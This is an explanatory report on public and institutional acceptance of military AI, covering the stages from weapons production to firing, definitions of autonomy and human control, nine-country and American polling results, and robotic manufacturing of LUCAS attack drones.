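# Public and institutional acceptance of AI in weapons production, targeting and firing

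## Which military tasks can be handed to AI, and who judges whether they should be?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) list its uses as intelligence and surveillance, logistics, back-office work, advice to commanders, cyber and electronic warfare, targeting, and weapons that kill without a person's approval. Public and academic debate has mostly focused on the last of these, which the researchers call an edge case. Militaries already use AI for much of the rest. Autonomous drones and ground robots are used in combat in Ukraine, and the United States reportedly chose targets with the help of AI in its 2026 air strikes on Iran.

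Someone may accept software that routes spare parts but object to software that chooses whom to kill, so a question about acceptance has to specify the task first. Acceptance means judging that a given use is appropriate or permissible. It differs from trust, because a gunner may be sure that a system works and still think it wrong to use. It also differs from willingness, because the same gunner may use the system under orders.

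### From the factory to the shot

An attack comes at the end of a long run of work, which falls roughly into six stages:

1. Design and production: engineers specify the weapon and its software, and a factory makes, assembles and inspects it.
2. Supply: staff forecast what units will need, then store, ship and repair it.
3. Intelligence analysis: analysts turn images, intercepted signals and reports into an account of who and what is where.
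4. Target identification: a person or a program finds and nominates people or objects that the force might attack.
5. Attack recommendation: a planner or a program proposes a particular target, a weapon and a time.
6. Engagement: the decision to fire on a particular target, and the firing itself.

Military tasks don't follow a strict order, because analysts keep watching while commanders plan. It is also easy to confuse identifying a target with choosing it. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a missile may find, track and identify potential targets, and even time its own shot, without counting as autonomous, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack.

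There is little evidence on the production stage, where autonomy would mean AI running the design, scheduling, machining, assembly or inspection of weapons with little human direction. The nearest official rules cover using AI to help write military software, not to run a factory. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the guidance on August 31 and that it took effect on September 8.

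"AI weapons production" can mean that AI makes weapons, as in a factory with no workers that turns out ordinary artillery shells, or that people make weapons containing AI, such as a drone that picks its own targets. The U.S. Department of Defense directive covers the design and development of autonomous weapons but excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, a category that would include a robot welder. When a pollster asks whether a country should develop AI weapons, or a newspaper reports that a firm is building them, the phrase most naturally refers to the finished weapon. Answers to such poll questions are therefore poor evidence of what people think about robots on the assembly line.

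### How close to killing, and how much the machine decides

Jungherr and colleagues base their nine-country survey on a scheme that sorts military AI by whether a system takes a direct part in lethal force and how much authority people give it. The two vary separately. An unsupervised warehouse system that reorders, packs and dispatches engine parts is highly automated but far removed from lethal force. A program can also be closely involved in lethal force with very little authority, for example if it shows an officer three possible strikes and waits for a decision.

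A weapon can be autonomous without being technically sophisticated. Landmines can work without any AI, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) because they go off without anyone choosing the victim.

The ICRC objects to saying that weapons "decide", on the grounds that a person always decides to launch the weapon and the legal duties fall on people. In the looser sense that people often use, a machine decides a matter if its output settles it before any person has a say.

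Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

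A weapon can have a human "in the loop" even if nobody steers it after launch. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies because a person chose its target. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. Such phrases also describe only one action at a time. An officer may approve every strike, and so be in the loop for firing, while nobody checks how software sifted the images on which each strike is based.

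A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person decides. The ICRC distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, but an ICRC question-and-answer guide lists both among the military uses of AI that pose significant risks, and points to the unreliability and unpredictability of decision-support software.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. In the ICRC's description, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, movement, a radar signal or something similar. When the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it has approved a type of target but does not choose the individual vehicle.

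By that definition, autonomous weapons are not new. They include mines, some of the guns that ships use against incoming missiles, the systems that protect some armoured vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. Except for mines, militaries generally use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator watching. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already set.

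Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in borderline cases, so a source that reports their use and one that knows of none can both be right. The U.S. Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive but counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes supervised weapons from lethal autonomous ones, and in January 2025 it knew of none of the latter in the U.S. inventory. An ICRC official, however, told Al-Monitor (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

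In September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, told delegates that these elements describe a system by what it can do rather than by the purpose its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

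Many people want something stronger than a human in the loop, usually called meaningful human control. Jungherr and colleagues say this requires a person who can understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the outcome. An exhausted operator who approves a strike every few seconds is in the loop but would not meet most of these requirements.

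The phrase has wide support partly because nobody has defined it precisely. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds it as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats called that standard deliberately vague in 2016 because the right level changes with the setting. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asked for negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia also called human control important, but said that each state should choose its own form of it and that new restrictions were unnecessary.

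### One drone, stage by stage

A hypothetical attack drone might be built in a robotic cell, a group of machines that pass parts to one another under one control program. The software may set the order of jobs, choose how to cut the airframe and scrap a wing that fails a scan. An engineer can refuse to approve the design, an inspector can hold back the batch, and the firm can decline the contract. The drone has its abilities before anyone gives it a target. Whoever wrote its recognition software, with or without AI's help, has largely determined what it will later classify as a tank.

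Planning software chooses a drone's depot, its route and the brigade that gets it first. A logistics officer can overrule the plan, and a driver can refuse the load. The software affects which commanders have drones available on a given day, but it doesn't choose whom they attack.

A surveillance aircraft over the front sends back more video than any team could watch, so image-analysis software selects the few seconds that reach an analyst. The analyst can dismiss what the software flags, but no one sees the footage it discards, so no one can overrule that choice.

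One of the flagged clips shows a vehicle, which the software labels an enemy troop carrier and adds to a list of possible targets. A targeting officer can remove the vehicle from the list, perhaps because an ambulance has much the same outline. Another program ranks the list and proposes attacking the carrier immediately with a particular drone. The commander can reject the proposal. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, this decision requires real judgement, because commanders and combatants must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful, whatever technical work machines have done for them.

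The same drone can fire in several modes. The operator may watch through its camera and press the button. The operator may instead mark the carrier and let the drone fly the last stretch by itself, which keeps a human in the loop because a person chose the target. In a third mode, the drone searches an area, finds a vehicle that fits its profile and attacks it while the operator watches, ready to abort. If jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can abort, and the last person who could have refused is the one who launched the drone. One-way drones can already select their own targets, according to Asia Times. On in den Bosch's reading, a drone with all these modes would fall under the states' description even when a person pressed the button, because the description depends on the drone's capability.

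One hard case falls between marking a target and searching for one. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. In den Bosch distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves from a class of objects from which the system picks. The swarm was sent against the first, but if it now hunts for single tanks in the area, it may be picking from the second without anyone having given a new order. Tan doubts that it is clear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike.

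### Who can refuse, and with what

Engineers, drivers, analysts and officers could each have stopped the drone at one point. Whether they would, and whether anyone would support them, depends on larger groups that can apply pressure in different ways.

The public can influence these decisions by voting, but only crudely. Few voters have any direct experience of military technology, so Jungherr and colleagues expect them to rely on broader beliefs about AI in ordinary life, machines making life-and-death decisions, and the use of force abroad. Public opinion can still leave a government free to proceed or give campaigners the backing they need for a restriction.

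Soldiers can refuse to serve, or refuse a particular order and take the consequences. They must also live with a system's mistakes at close range and bear legal duties that no machine can bear. AI researchers can similarly decline military work or resign from it, which hurts an employer most when their skills are hard to replace. Their refusal comes before the weapon exists, while soldiers usually refuse after it has been built and paid for.

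Companies that supply AI models to defence ministries can forbid certain uses in their contracts. A ministry can then go elsewhere or push back, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, an American AI developer, over the limits the company wanted. The ICRC directly asks such firms to avoid contributing to violations of the laws of war, and warns them that military work may expose their staff and customers to harm.

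Governments have the most direct control, through law and budgets, and both apply when a ministry buys a weapon. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on this procurement stage, when officials specify how people and machines will interact and lawyers review the weapon. Legislatures can ask for information as well as withhold money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress requires an annual report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the country has approved and deployed.

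International law is developing more slowly. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to agree on specific bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. Al-Monitor reported that they repeated the call in August 2026 and warned that the world was close to a "moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines acting autonomously. The treaty's members met in Geneva that November and agreed to more talks, but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

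## How does public support change from analysis to firing?

The delegates in Geneva were arguing about weapons that select their own targets, which are used in the last stage of an attack. To study public opinion on earlier stages too, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries to judge six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to killing without human intervention.

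Ipsos, a polling company, ran the survey online with 1,000 adults in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It set quotas for age, gender and region so that each sample resembled the country's internet users, and it excluded people who answered too quickly or failed attention checks. The main text gives the survey date as January 2026, but the appendix gives 28 January to 2 March, so some people may have answered after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became news.

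### Six uses in nine countries

Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The scale therefore measures acceptance, not trust. These are the six items, with the category to which the researchers assigned each:

- Satellite images (non-lethal decision support): "The military uses AI to analyze satellite images and identify enemy supply routes."
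- Evacuation (non-lethal, human in the loop): "AI systems analyze current combat information and recommend safe evacuation routes."
- Jamming drones (non-lethal, autonomous): "An AI system controls drones that specifically disrupt enemy communications."
- Finding targets (lethal decision support): "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes."
- Suggesting attacks (lethal, human in the loop): AI systems "make suggestions for attack options" from real-time data during combat.
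- Autonomous defence (lethal, autonomous): a defence system under AI control "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention."

The survey's lethal items follow the last stages of an attack fairly closely, from target identification through recommendation to engagement. No item covers production, so the survey adds nothing to the thin evidence on that stage. The item closest to supply is evacuation planning.

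The survey items are worded less clearly than the categories they represent, because only the autonomous-defence item mentions what people do or don't do. Respondents who read that AI suggests attack options had to guess whether an officer approves each one, and any who guessed wrong were rating a different system from the one the researchers had in mind.

The table gives the average ratings, with the countries in order of overall support. The last row is a simple average of the nine national figures.

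| | Satellite images | Evacuation | Jamming drones | Finding targets | Suggesting attacks | Autonomous defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
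| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Simple average | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 |

The autonomous defence system ranked last in all nine countries. People in every country also rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones. The difference was statistically significant in each country and ranged from about 0.1 of a point in Taiwan to nearly 0.6 in the United Kingdom.

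The non-lethal uses lead on three-item averages, but not in every comparison between individual uses. Spanish and Taiwanese respondents rated finding targets for air strikes slightly above planning evacuations. Germans rated finding targets level with jamming enemy communications.

Autonomous defence accounts for nearly half of the gap in support between lethal and non-lethal uses of AI. On simple averages, support for the lethal uses is 0.35 of a point lower, but only 0.19 lower when autonomous defence is excluded. Support falls by about a third of a point in total between analysing satellite images and suggesting attacks, then by another 0.42 between suggesting attacks and autonomous defence, where the AI kills by itself.

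Several things change at once in that last step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human control. The software goes from advising to destroying, and the wording rules out human intervention, which the other items didn't mention. The purpose also changes from attack to defence, which probably raised the rating. A system that defends is easier to approve of than one that goes looking for people, and "enemy units on the battlefield" leaves out civilians. Jungherr and colleagues call their wording conservative for this reason, and the 4.51 is best read as a rating of a mild version of an autonomous weapon.

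The same ordering also appears outside the military. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. They found that people tend to favour AI where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and are warier where it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights.

### How favourable is a rating of four?

Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5 and write that every average in every country lies above it. The midpoint is 4, so the British rating of autonomous defence, 3.89, falls below it, as they later say. The other 53 averages in the table are above it.

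Sampling error could explain the small British shortfall, given the wide spread of the 767 answers. Germany's 4.15 is only just above the midpoint. It is fairer to describe each public as divided over autonomous defence than to say that the British reject it and the Germans accept it.

An average near the middle can also come from very different sets of answers. In every country, answers varied more for the autonomous system than for any other use. Among Americans, the standard deviation, a measure of this variation, was 1.97 points, almost exactly what it would be if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven ratings. The American average of 4.31 therefore doesn't mean that the typical American was lukewarm, and it doesn't show what share of Americans object.

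Respondents could answer "cannot assess" instead of giving a rating, and the share of such answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. The averages exclude these answers. Of the 9,000 respondents, 1,097 rated none of the six uses. Women, older people, people with less education and people with stronger principled opposition to lethal autonomy were more likely to do so. The averages therefore probably overstate public support for military AI slightly, especially in France.

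Small differences between countries are weak evidence of real differences in support. The researchers' checks suggest that people in different countries may use the scale somewhat differently, so a 5 in China may not mean quite the same as a 5 in Finland. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

The choice of countries is a more serious limit. The survey omits Ukraine and Russia, where people live with these weapons, as well as Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which are important to military AI.

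### What people who accept military AI believe

Jungherr and colleagues used sets of statements to measure people's views of AI, machines that kill and military force, and to find out which of these broader beliefs go with the ratings. The statements on AI's benefits included whether it would bring economic growth and help governments plan. Those on principled opposition covered whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, whether using lethal ones is morally unacceptable, and whether machines should ever decide about life and death without human control.

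The researchers then used a regression, a method that estimates how support differs between people who differ in one belief but are alike in the others. They measured each belief in standard deviations so that the beliefs could be compared, and kept support on the seven-point scale. The table shows how many points higher or lower people rated military AI when they were one standard deviation above average on each belief.

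| Belief | All six uses | Non-lethal uses | Lethal uses | Autonomous defence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings benefits | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.74 |
| AI brings risks | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.13 |

Belief in AI's benefits matters most in every column. A person well disposed towards AI in civilian life rates the six military uses almost two-thirds of a point higher than an average person with otherwise similar views. For the autonomous system, the difference is about three-quarters of a point.

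Principled opposition has almost no connection with overall support, with an estimate of −0.02 that can't be distinguished from zero. This is partly because strong opponents of lethal autonomy are very slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses and less favourable to the lethal ones, which cancels out in the average. For the autonomous system alone, the link is clearly negative at −0.17. People who object to machines that kill don't seem to extend that objection to analysing satellite images. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison before they collected the data, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

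The −0.17 is oddly small given the answers to the opposition statements. The statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged 6.05 out of 7 among Americans, 6.13 among the British and 6.17 among Germans. Yet Americans and Germans then rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention slightly above neutral.

Some of them may have thought that soldiers who switch on a defensive system still control it. Others may agree with a moral rule in general but relax it for a case that sounds useful. Either way, agreement with the rule poorly predicts what people will tolerate, which is a reason to be cautious about polls that ask only about the rule.

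Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who worry about AI would be less favourable to its military use, but these people were slightly more favourable, even to the autonomous system. The researchers suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own side to have it because rivals will. They also suggest that some people see AI as important and so rate both its benefits and its risks highly.

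The result may also reflect some people's habit of choosing the high end of any scale. Nearly all of the statements ran in the same direction, so these people would score high on benefits, risks and support alike. That would produce a positive link where none exists and hide part of the effect of principled opposition. Ipsos removed respondents who gave the same answer to everything too quickly, but people with a milder form of the habit would remain. Confidence in the international order was also associated with more support, although the researchers had predicted less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

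Hawkish people, who think that military force is sometimes necessary and that their country needs a strong army, were more favourable to every group of uses. The effect was weakest for the autonomous system. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were also slightly more accepting of military AI. In the United Kingdom and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were slightly more accepting.

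These links are all between answers that people gave in one sitting, so they don't establish that a good experience with a chatbot makes anyone more willing to accept AI in air strikes. But they make it unlikely that most people think about military AI mainly in terms of killer robots.

### How wording changes the answer in American polls

Average ratings can't show whether a majority objects to something, but ordinary opinion polls can. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults on March 6–8, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that lobbies on technology policy. The results in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) include two figures that look hard to reconcile:

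- 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should "involve meaningful human judgment" and not "be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". 11% disagreed.
- 29% agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" when to kill in war, with no person making the final decision. 57% disagreed.

For each statement, 14% of respondents were unsure. The shares who agreed with each add up to 104%, so at least 4% agreed with both. If the same people were unsure both times, at least 18% agreed with both.

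Such people may have been consistent. The 75% statement is easy to agree with, because anyone who disagrees appears to want machines left entirely in charge. A person could agree whether they want officers to approve every shot or only to set the rules and then let the weapon operate on its own. Because the other question includes the word "ever", someone who would allow a single exception, perhaps for a base under sudden attack, has reason to agree, even if they want human judgement in every other case.

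The format of the question about deciding alone adds some noise to the results. It begins "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or no, but the answers run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so some respondents may have been unsure what they were disagreeing with. The question also came straight after a statement praising human judgement, which could have made people less willing to grant exceptions.

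Two more specific questions in the same Americans for Responsible Innovation poll are better evidence. About 73% said they would support requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life, and about 73% said American military policy should contain such a rule. Support was therefore almost as high as it was for vague "judgment", although an operator's approval is a much stricter requirement and current American policy doesn't include it. People may want an operator to approve each use of force, or they may not distinguish between approval and judgment. Neither question mentioned any drawback, such as a slower response to an attack.

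The sponsor chose the questions during a political fight in which it had taken a side. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, announced the results for the group and quoted its president, Brad Carson, in favour of mandatory human oversight. The announcement includes the 75% but not the 29%. Carson had also just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which had refused to let its model run fully autonomous weapons. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the group published the full wording and percentages.

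A poll without such a sponsor gives a useful check. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 American adults on March 19–23, using randomly dialled numbers. It asked about two military uses:

| | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in surveillance for security purposes | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| AI to select military targets | 36% | 51% | 13% |

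Support again falls as the use gets closer to killing, this time by nine points. But overall support is far lower than in the nine-country survey, where Americans rated using AI to find targets 4.85 on average, well above neutral.

The wording probably explains part of the difference, because to "select" targets sounds like making the choice rather than drawing up a list, as "identify potential targets" suggests. Quinnipiac also offered no middle answer, and its telephone sample could include people who rarely go online. Timing may matter too, since most of the nine-country interviews took place before the press reported, in early March, that AI had helped to choose targets in Iran, and Quinnipiac's took place afterwards. Without an experiment, nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The order in which Americans rank the uses is more reliable evidence than any particular level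 of support.

Support varied much more by political party than by task. On target selection, 56% of Republicans were in favour, compared with 20% of Democrats, a difference four times as large as the gap in support between surveillance and targeting. Opposition to AI target selection was also higher among the youngest adults, born from 1997 on (69%), than among the oldest group (32%). Some respondents may have been judging the administration and its war as much as the software.

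The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 81% of Americans would want both an AI tool and a person to read their medical scans, even if the tool were proven to be more accurate than a person. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone. At least some of the demand for a human in the loop may therefore have little to do with weapons.

People also answer differently when asked about having autonomous weapons rather than letting them fire. In a February 2026 poll reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49% wanted research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment and 21% wanted deployment.

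### Has opinion changed since 2018?

Campaigners can still cite a poll that covers far more countries. In December 2018, Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about lethal autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, 61% opposed their use in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, paid for the poll, and Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition at the time.

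Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and reached 74% in South Korea and Hungary. It was lowest in India, at 37%, and Israel, at 41%. When Ipsos asked opponents what concerned them most, two-thirds chose the moral objection to letting machines kill, and 54% chose the weapons' lack of accountability.

Ipsos ran both the 2018 and 2026 surveys, but comparing them does not show that resistance to autonomous weapons collapsed, because they report different measures. In 2018, 72% of Germans and 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, while the 2026 results are average ratings of autonomous defence, 4.15 out of 7 in Germany and 4.98 in China.

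The figures don't support that conclusion, because the two surveys asked about different things. The 2018 question began by telling people that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of these weapons, which hinted that something might be wrong with them. It then described systems that choose and attack targets on their own in war, as distinct from existing drones. The 2026 survey asked people to rate how appropriate a defensive system was, in a list with five milder uses. The 2018 survey also counted opponents, while the 2026 survey averaged ratings, so identical opinions would have produced different-looking results.

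The two surveys also covered different sets of places. Finland and Taiwan, two of the nine places in the 2026 survey, were not in the 2018 poll. The 2026 survey did not include Turkey, South Korea, India or Israel, which were at the two extremes in 2018.

Even the trend the campaign reported is uncertain. Human Rights Watch compared the 61% with 56% in a January 2017 poll and concluded that public sentiment was hardening, but the earlier poll covered 23 countries and used a slightly different question. Opposition in China had apparently risen by 24 percentage points in less than two years, a jump large enough to suggest that the new wording or the samples contributed to it.

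The surveys also found opposite age patterns. In 2018, opposition rose with age and peaked among people aged 50 to 64. In the 2026 surveys, older people were more favourable to military AI, and in Quinnipiac's American poll young people were the most hostile. Younger people may have turned against the technology since 2018, but differences in the questions and countries could also explain the reversal.

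Even within the United States, polls are hard to compare because each pollster asked about something different. In 2018, 52% of Americans opposed the use of autonomous weapons. In 2025, 48% opposed their development, according to Gallup. In March 2026, 57% rejected the idea that these weapons should ever decide alone to kill. The apparent fall and rise in opposition may therefore reflect the different questions rather than a change in opinion.

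Later polls in 2026 are better evidence of attitudes to AI in general than to AI weapons. In late July, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Both results are consistent with the public wanting people to approve the use of force. But people may accept AI they distrust, and "human control" of AI in general could mean anything from an off switch to a law.

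Quinnipiac has the closest thing to trend data because it has asked Americans the same general question about AI three times. In April 2025, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Belief in AI's benefits is the strongest predictor in the nine-country survey, so this shift may also have made Americans less willing to accept military AI. However, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results can't show whether people who change their minds about AI also change their minds about AI in war.

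## Do people accept AI running weapons production?

There is no good evidence on whether people accept AI running weapons production, because no pollster appears to have asked. Known surveys cover satellite images, air-strike targets and weapons that fire by themselves. The nine-country survey covers six military uses of AI, starting with image analysis, but not weapons production. A wider poll on AI may include a relevant question that has gone unnoticed, so this finding is provisional.

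A lack of polling on AI in weapons production doesn't show that people accept it. Pollsters tend to follow the news, which has mostly been about targeting and autonomous weapons. Support rises as a task gets further from killing, but it may not be highest for factories. AI in a factory raises questions that AI reading a satellite photograph doesn't, such as who loses a job, who gets hurt if a machine mishandles explosives, and how many more weapons a country can afford. Someone could vote against a plant for these reasons without having any moral objection to a robot making shells.

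### Polls on research and deployment

The closest poll is one that Morning Consult ran on February 25, 2026, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) gives the answers of 1,976 American adults, interviewed online:

- 79% wanted a person to have the last word every time the military uses lethal force.
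- 49% wanted to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them.
- 21% wanted to develop and deploy them.
- 13% opposed any research.

The figures on research and deployment leave 17% who took none of those positions, presumably because they were unsure.

The poll covered policies towards AI-controlled weapons, not who or what would build them, so its results can't show that Americans would let AI make weapons but not fire them.

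Research also does not require mass production, since a laboratory can study a few prototypes. A government has little reason to mass-produce a weapon it has decided not to deploy, so many of the 49% might oppose a production line for AI-controlled weapons, whether people or robots ran it. To compare AI production with AI firing, a pollster would have to keep the weapon the same and change the job AI does.

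In the same poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them. The statement gave two reasons to agree: understanding the technology and defending against enemies who might use it. This result adds little evidence of stronger support. The 49% and the 21% already add up to 70%, and both ways of counting give 79% among Republicans, so the two questions probably picked out much the same people.

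Three-quarters of respondents said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and people who think so may also doubt that software can judge whether a fuse is safe. But people may not have thought much about the subject. In the memo ITIF published, 56% said they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and they have probably thought even less about how missile casings are made.

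A 2025 Gallup survey has the same limitation, as it asked about the finished weapon. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Many of the Americans surveyed saw promise in military AI, but for detecting threats, analysing intelligence and making operations safer.

Logistics is somewhat closer to manufacturing. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which participants found AI acceptable in logistical support but not in lethal decisions. That suggests people don't reject every military use of AI just because the end result is a weapon. But software that runs a factory may affect whether a shell works, unlike software that manages its delivery.

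### Attitudes to factories and jobs

In the poll behind the Reagan Foundation's *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan, Ukraine*, 88% of Americans surveyed said the United States needs greater manufacturing capacity. They had just heard about China's lead in shipbuilding, which made it hard to say no. The question was about how much the country should be able to make, so respondents could agree whether they pictured newly hired welders or robots doing the work.

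Worry about jobs might make people less willing to accept AI in weapons production. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, seven in ten Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. The question was about jobs in general, and arms plants may be unusual. Williams (2026), in *Defense Business Brief*, covers a House field hearing that September on the shortage of welders and other skilled tradespeople. Robots don't displace anyone when they fill jobs nobody has applied for, but workers in a town that depends on one munitions plant may still worry.

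Pessimism about AI in general could also reduce support for robot-run weapons factories. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), only 26% of American adult citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on society. In the nine-country survey, belief in AI's benefits was associated with support for every group of military uses, but nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds for weapons production.

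### What the robots do in the LUCAS project

The Pentagon is already paying for robotic production. LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone that Americans reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. US forces have deployed it in the war with Iran, and the Pentagon plans to mass-produce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

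In November 2026 the Californian robotics company Machina (formerly Machina Labs) won a $9 million contract to demonstrate that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026). *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company must still "develop and qualify" the metal airframe, so the design has yet to pass the military's tests. The airframe is only the drone's body, and the drone also needs an engine, electronics and a warhead.

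The fullest account of how Machina's system divides the work is Aerospace & Defense Technology's *How Machina Labs Is Reshaping Defense Manufacturing with AI-Driven 7-Axis Robotics*, which relies largely on an interview with the chief executive, Edward Mehr. For the design step, Geekweek Interia's *USA będą produkować drony w ciężarówkach jeżdżących po drogach* (2026), from a Polish technology site, adds some detail on LUCAS. Together they suggest roughly this division:

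| Step | Software and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI agents generate dozens of variants, which then go through simulation | Specify what the drone must do, such as its payload and range |
| Preparation | Software generates instructions for the robots | Manufacturing engineers prepare the part and settle the final "recipe" |
| Forming | Two robotic arms press a metal sheet into shape, little by little | Technicians operate the robots through a tablet-style screen |
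| Finishing | Robots trim the part, cut holes, heat-treat it and scan it | Workers handle materials and do finishing work |
| Joining | Robots are due to weld and assemble parts in a planned factory | Workers have welded the panels of a fuel tank by hand |

Mehr says that the robots "decide where to go on the part" and how far to bend it, which is a narrow kind of decision. Engineers have already fixed the shape, and the robots work out how to form it without the matching moulds that a conventional press needs. They don't decide what the factory makes, how many or for whom. Planning the arms' paths still takes enough human work that the US Air Force's research laboratory has funded a project to automate it.

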